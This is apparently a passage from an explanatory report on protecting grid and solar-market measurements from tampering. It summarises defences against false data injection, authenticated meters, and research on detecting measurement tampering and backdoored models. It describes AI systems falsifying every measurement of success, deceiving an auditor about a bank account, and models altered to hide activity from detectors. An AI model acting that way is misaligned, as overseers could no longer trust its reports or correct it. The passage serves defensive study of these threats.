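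The control centre has to undo the shuffling. It can use a secret key shared with the sender, which takes less than 2 milliseconds. It can also predict what each sensor should report and match the incoming values to the predictions, which takes about 90 milliseconds. A reinforcement learner chooses how many sensors to shuffle, which ones, and how many to recover by each method.

Haider and colleagues score the defence by its percentage of stealthy attacks, which is the share of injections that reach their intended sensors multiplied by the share of affected sensors that the test misses. On a standard test grid with 14 connection points, all injections reached their targets without shuffling, and the test missed 30.6% of the affected sensors. With the trained defender, 31.6% of injections reached their targets and the test missed 6.9% of the affected sensors, for a score of 2.2%.

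This score suits an attacker who needs to falsify a particular sensor's reading. It is too generous where any false reading can do harm, because it doesn't count an undetected error on the wrong sensor as stealthy. For a learner that could profit from an error on any sensor, the more relevant figure is the share of affected sensors the test missed, about 7%.

The next table compares attacks prepared in advance with those of the learning attacker, both against the defender that Haider and colleagues trained by Q-learning. Estimation error is the difference between the recovered and original readings at the attacker's targets.

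| Grid size (connection points) | Stealthy attacks: prepared → learning | Detection: prepared → learning | Estimation error: prepared → learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 2.2% → 2.6% | 93.2% → 92.5% | 15% → 38% |
| 57 | 2.9% → 1.8% | 93.6% → 93.8% | 32% → 58% |
| 118 | 1.7% → 1.1% | 93.4% → 92.1% | 5% → 21% |

The learning attacker barely reduced the detection rate, although its reward encouraged it to. But on all three grids it did far more damage than the prepared attacks. Judged by detection rate alone, the defence would have looked about as good as before.

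This is limited evidence that the check can withstand training. The attacker first trained for only 10,000 steps, then the defenders trained against it before it trained again. It was also an outsider trying to corrupt a grid, and its reward included no meter reading. The experiment therefore shows how one learner adapted to a residual test, but not how a plant controller would adapt to a bound on the meter reading that determines its reward.

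The shared key is a weak point. When the key leaked and a fifth of the sensors were shuffled, stealthy attacks rose to 46.2%, compared with 30.6% without shuffling, because the failed attempt to restore the labels put some of the false data back on its targets. Using predictions for some of the sensors limits this exposure, but Haider and colleagues have not yet measured how well shuffling and prediction work together when the key leaks.

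The trained defender also ran on real-time hardware with 18 simulated measuring devices and one physical one. By the end of the session, it had detected 83.2% of the attacks, about ten percentage points fewer than in simulation. The new labels took effect an average of about 0.08 seconds after each reshuffle, or 2.6% of the three-second cycle.

ROAM assumes that the measuring devices give correct readings. Shuffling labels can expose data that someone altered on the way to the control centre, but not errors from a badly calibrated meter or a heated thermometer, because those readings are wrong whatever label they carry.

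### Meters that can prove where data came from

Authenticated meters have the same limitation. A meter can cryptographically sign each reading, which lets the market confirm that the reading came from that meter and has not been changed since. But the signature would be equally valid on one of the Spanish readings that put midday output at midnight. All 144,721 events in SolarChain's log passed a test for later alteration, but Ou and colleagues point out that such a log can preserve a false input perfectly.

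Authentication helps against tampering because it removes the easiest place to interfere, but it doesn't stop a learner from exploiting a fault inside the meter. To catch that, the operator needs a second measurement that doesn't share the fault.

Suppose a meter is badly wrong 1% of the time. Two meters with unrelated faults will both be wrong in the same hour only 0.01% of the time, and they will seldom be wrong by the same amount. But if both have the same software error, they will agree on the false value, and the second meter adds no information. The same applies to checks, and Ou and colleagues caution that when several rules all derive from one calculated bound, their agreement is not independent confirmation.

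Good second sources for a solar plant would therefore be different kinds of instruments, such as a grid company's meter at the other end of the cable or a satellite that estimates sunlight.

### Looking for traces of tampering

Extra measurements help less if a capable system can falsify all of them. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) studied this case with language models in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. They made four sets of examples in which several measurements all indicate success. Without seeing the true answers, a detector has to distinguish "real positives", where the success is genuine, from "fake positives", where every measurement has been falsified.

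In the simplest set, short computer programs may remove a diamond from a vault. Three measurements test whether the vault's contents are shiny enough, hard enough and labelled "Diamond". A program can remove the diamond and pass all three tests by leaving a hard rock in its place and changing the code that reports the other two properties.

The detector learns from trusted examples, where the researchers know the measurements are right, and from a larger set of untrusted ones. For the diamond, there were 5,000 trusted programs and 20,000 untrusted ones, of which 10% were fake positives. This imitates a common situation in which people understand an agent's early, simple behaviour and can vouch for it, but can't do the same for its behaviour after further training.

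One of the more successful methods relies on failed attempts at tampering. If two measurements indicate that the diamond is safe and a third indicates that it isn't, something like tampering has probably occurred. Researchers first train a model to predict the measurements, then look for a pattern in its internal activity that marks these inconsistent cases. They use the same pattern to search for tampering in cases where all the measurements agree.

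They scored each method by the chance that it rates a random real positive above a random fake one, so guessing scores 0.5.

- On the diamond programs, four methods beat the simple baselines. The paper is inconsistent about how close they came to a detector trained on the true answers.
- Another set contains stories in which an AI has to make a profit and may deceive the auditor who checks its bank account. The method based on inconsistent measurements did best but was far from perfect, and some baselines did worse than guessing.
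- The same method beat the baselines on a set of artificial text-editing puzzles, again by less than a detector with the true answers.
- On programs that pass their tests but may be wrong, no method improved much on the baselines.

Roger and colleagues consider the last two sets less realistic because they contain no failed attempts that leave strong evidence. At a power plant, such evidence might be an hour in which the learner had altered the generation meter but not the export meter. A learner that altered both from the start would leave no such evidence.

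The score doesn't require choosing a threshold, whereas a market has to decide which readings to pay for. The researchers also created the false measurements themselves instead of training a model to tamper, so the results can't show how the methods would perform after a learner had trained against them.

A follow-up, *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, treats the problem as a special case of training a strong model with labels from a weaker supervisor, and argues that detecting tampering is more likely to succeed than solving the general problem. A reader commenting on *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, a post about the original paper, objects that for most important tasks nobody can build the reliable, redundant measurements the approach needs. The objection is weaker for electricity, which an operator can meter at several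 points, than for a task such as giving good advice.

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, look for unusual processing by making many small random changes to a model's weights. They record how the model's errors change on a set of trusted inputs and on the input under test. If the model handles the test input in the usual way, the errors should rise and fall together, so the method flags the input when they don't.

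The method's main tests use backdoors, hidden triggers planted in a model to make it misbehave. On image models, with seven kinds of backdoor and four data sets, the method scored 0.93 on a standard measure of defence, compared with 0.83 for the next best. It also worked on language models altered to hide their unusual activity from detectors that read it directly. To use it on a plant controller, an operator would need access to the controller's weights and a set of past decisions based on readings known to be right.
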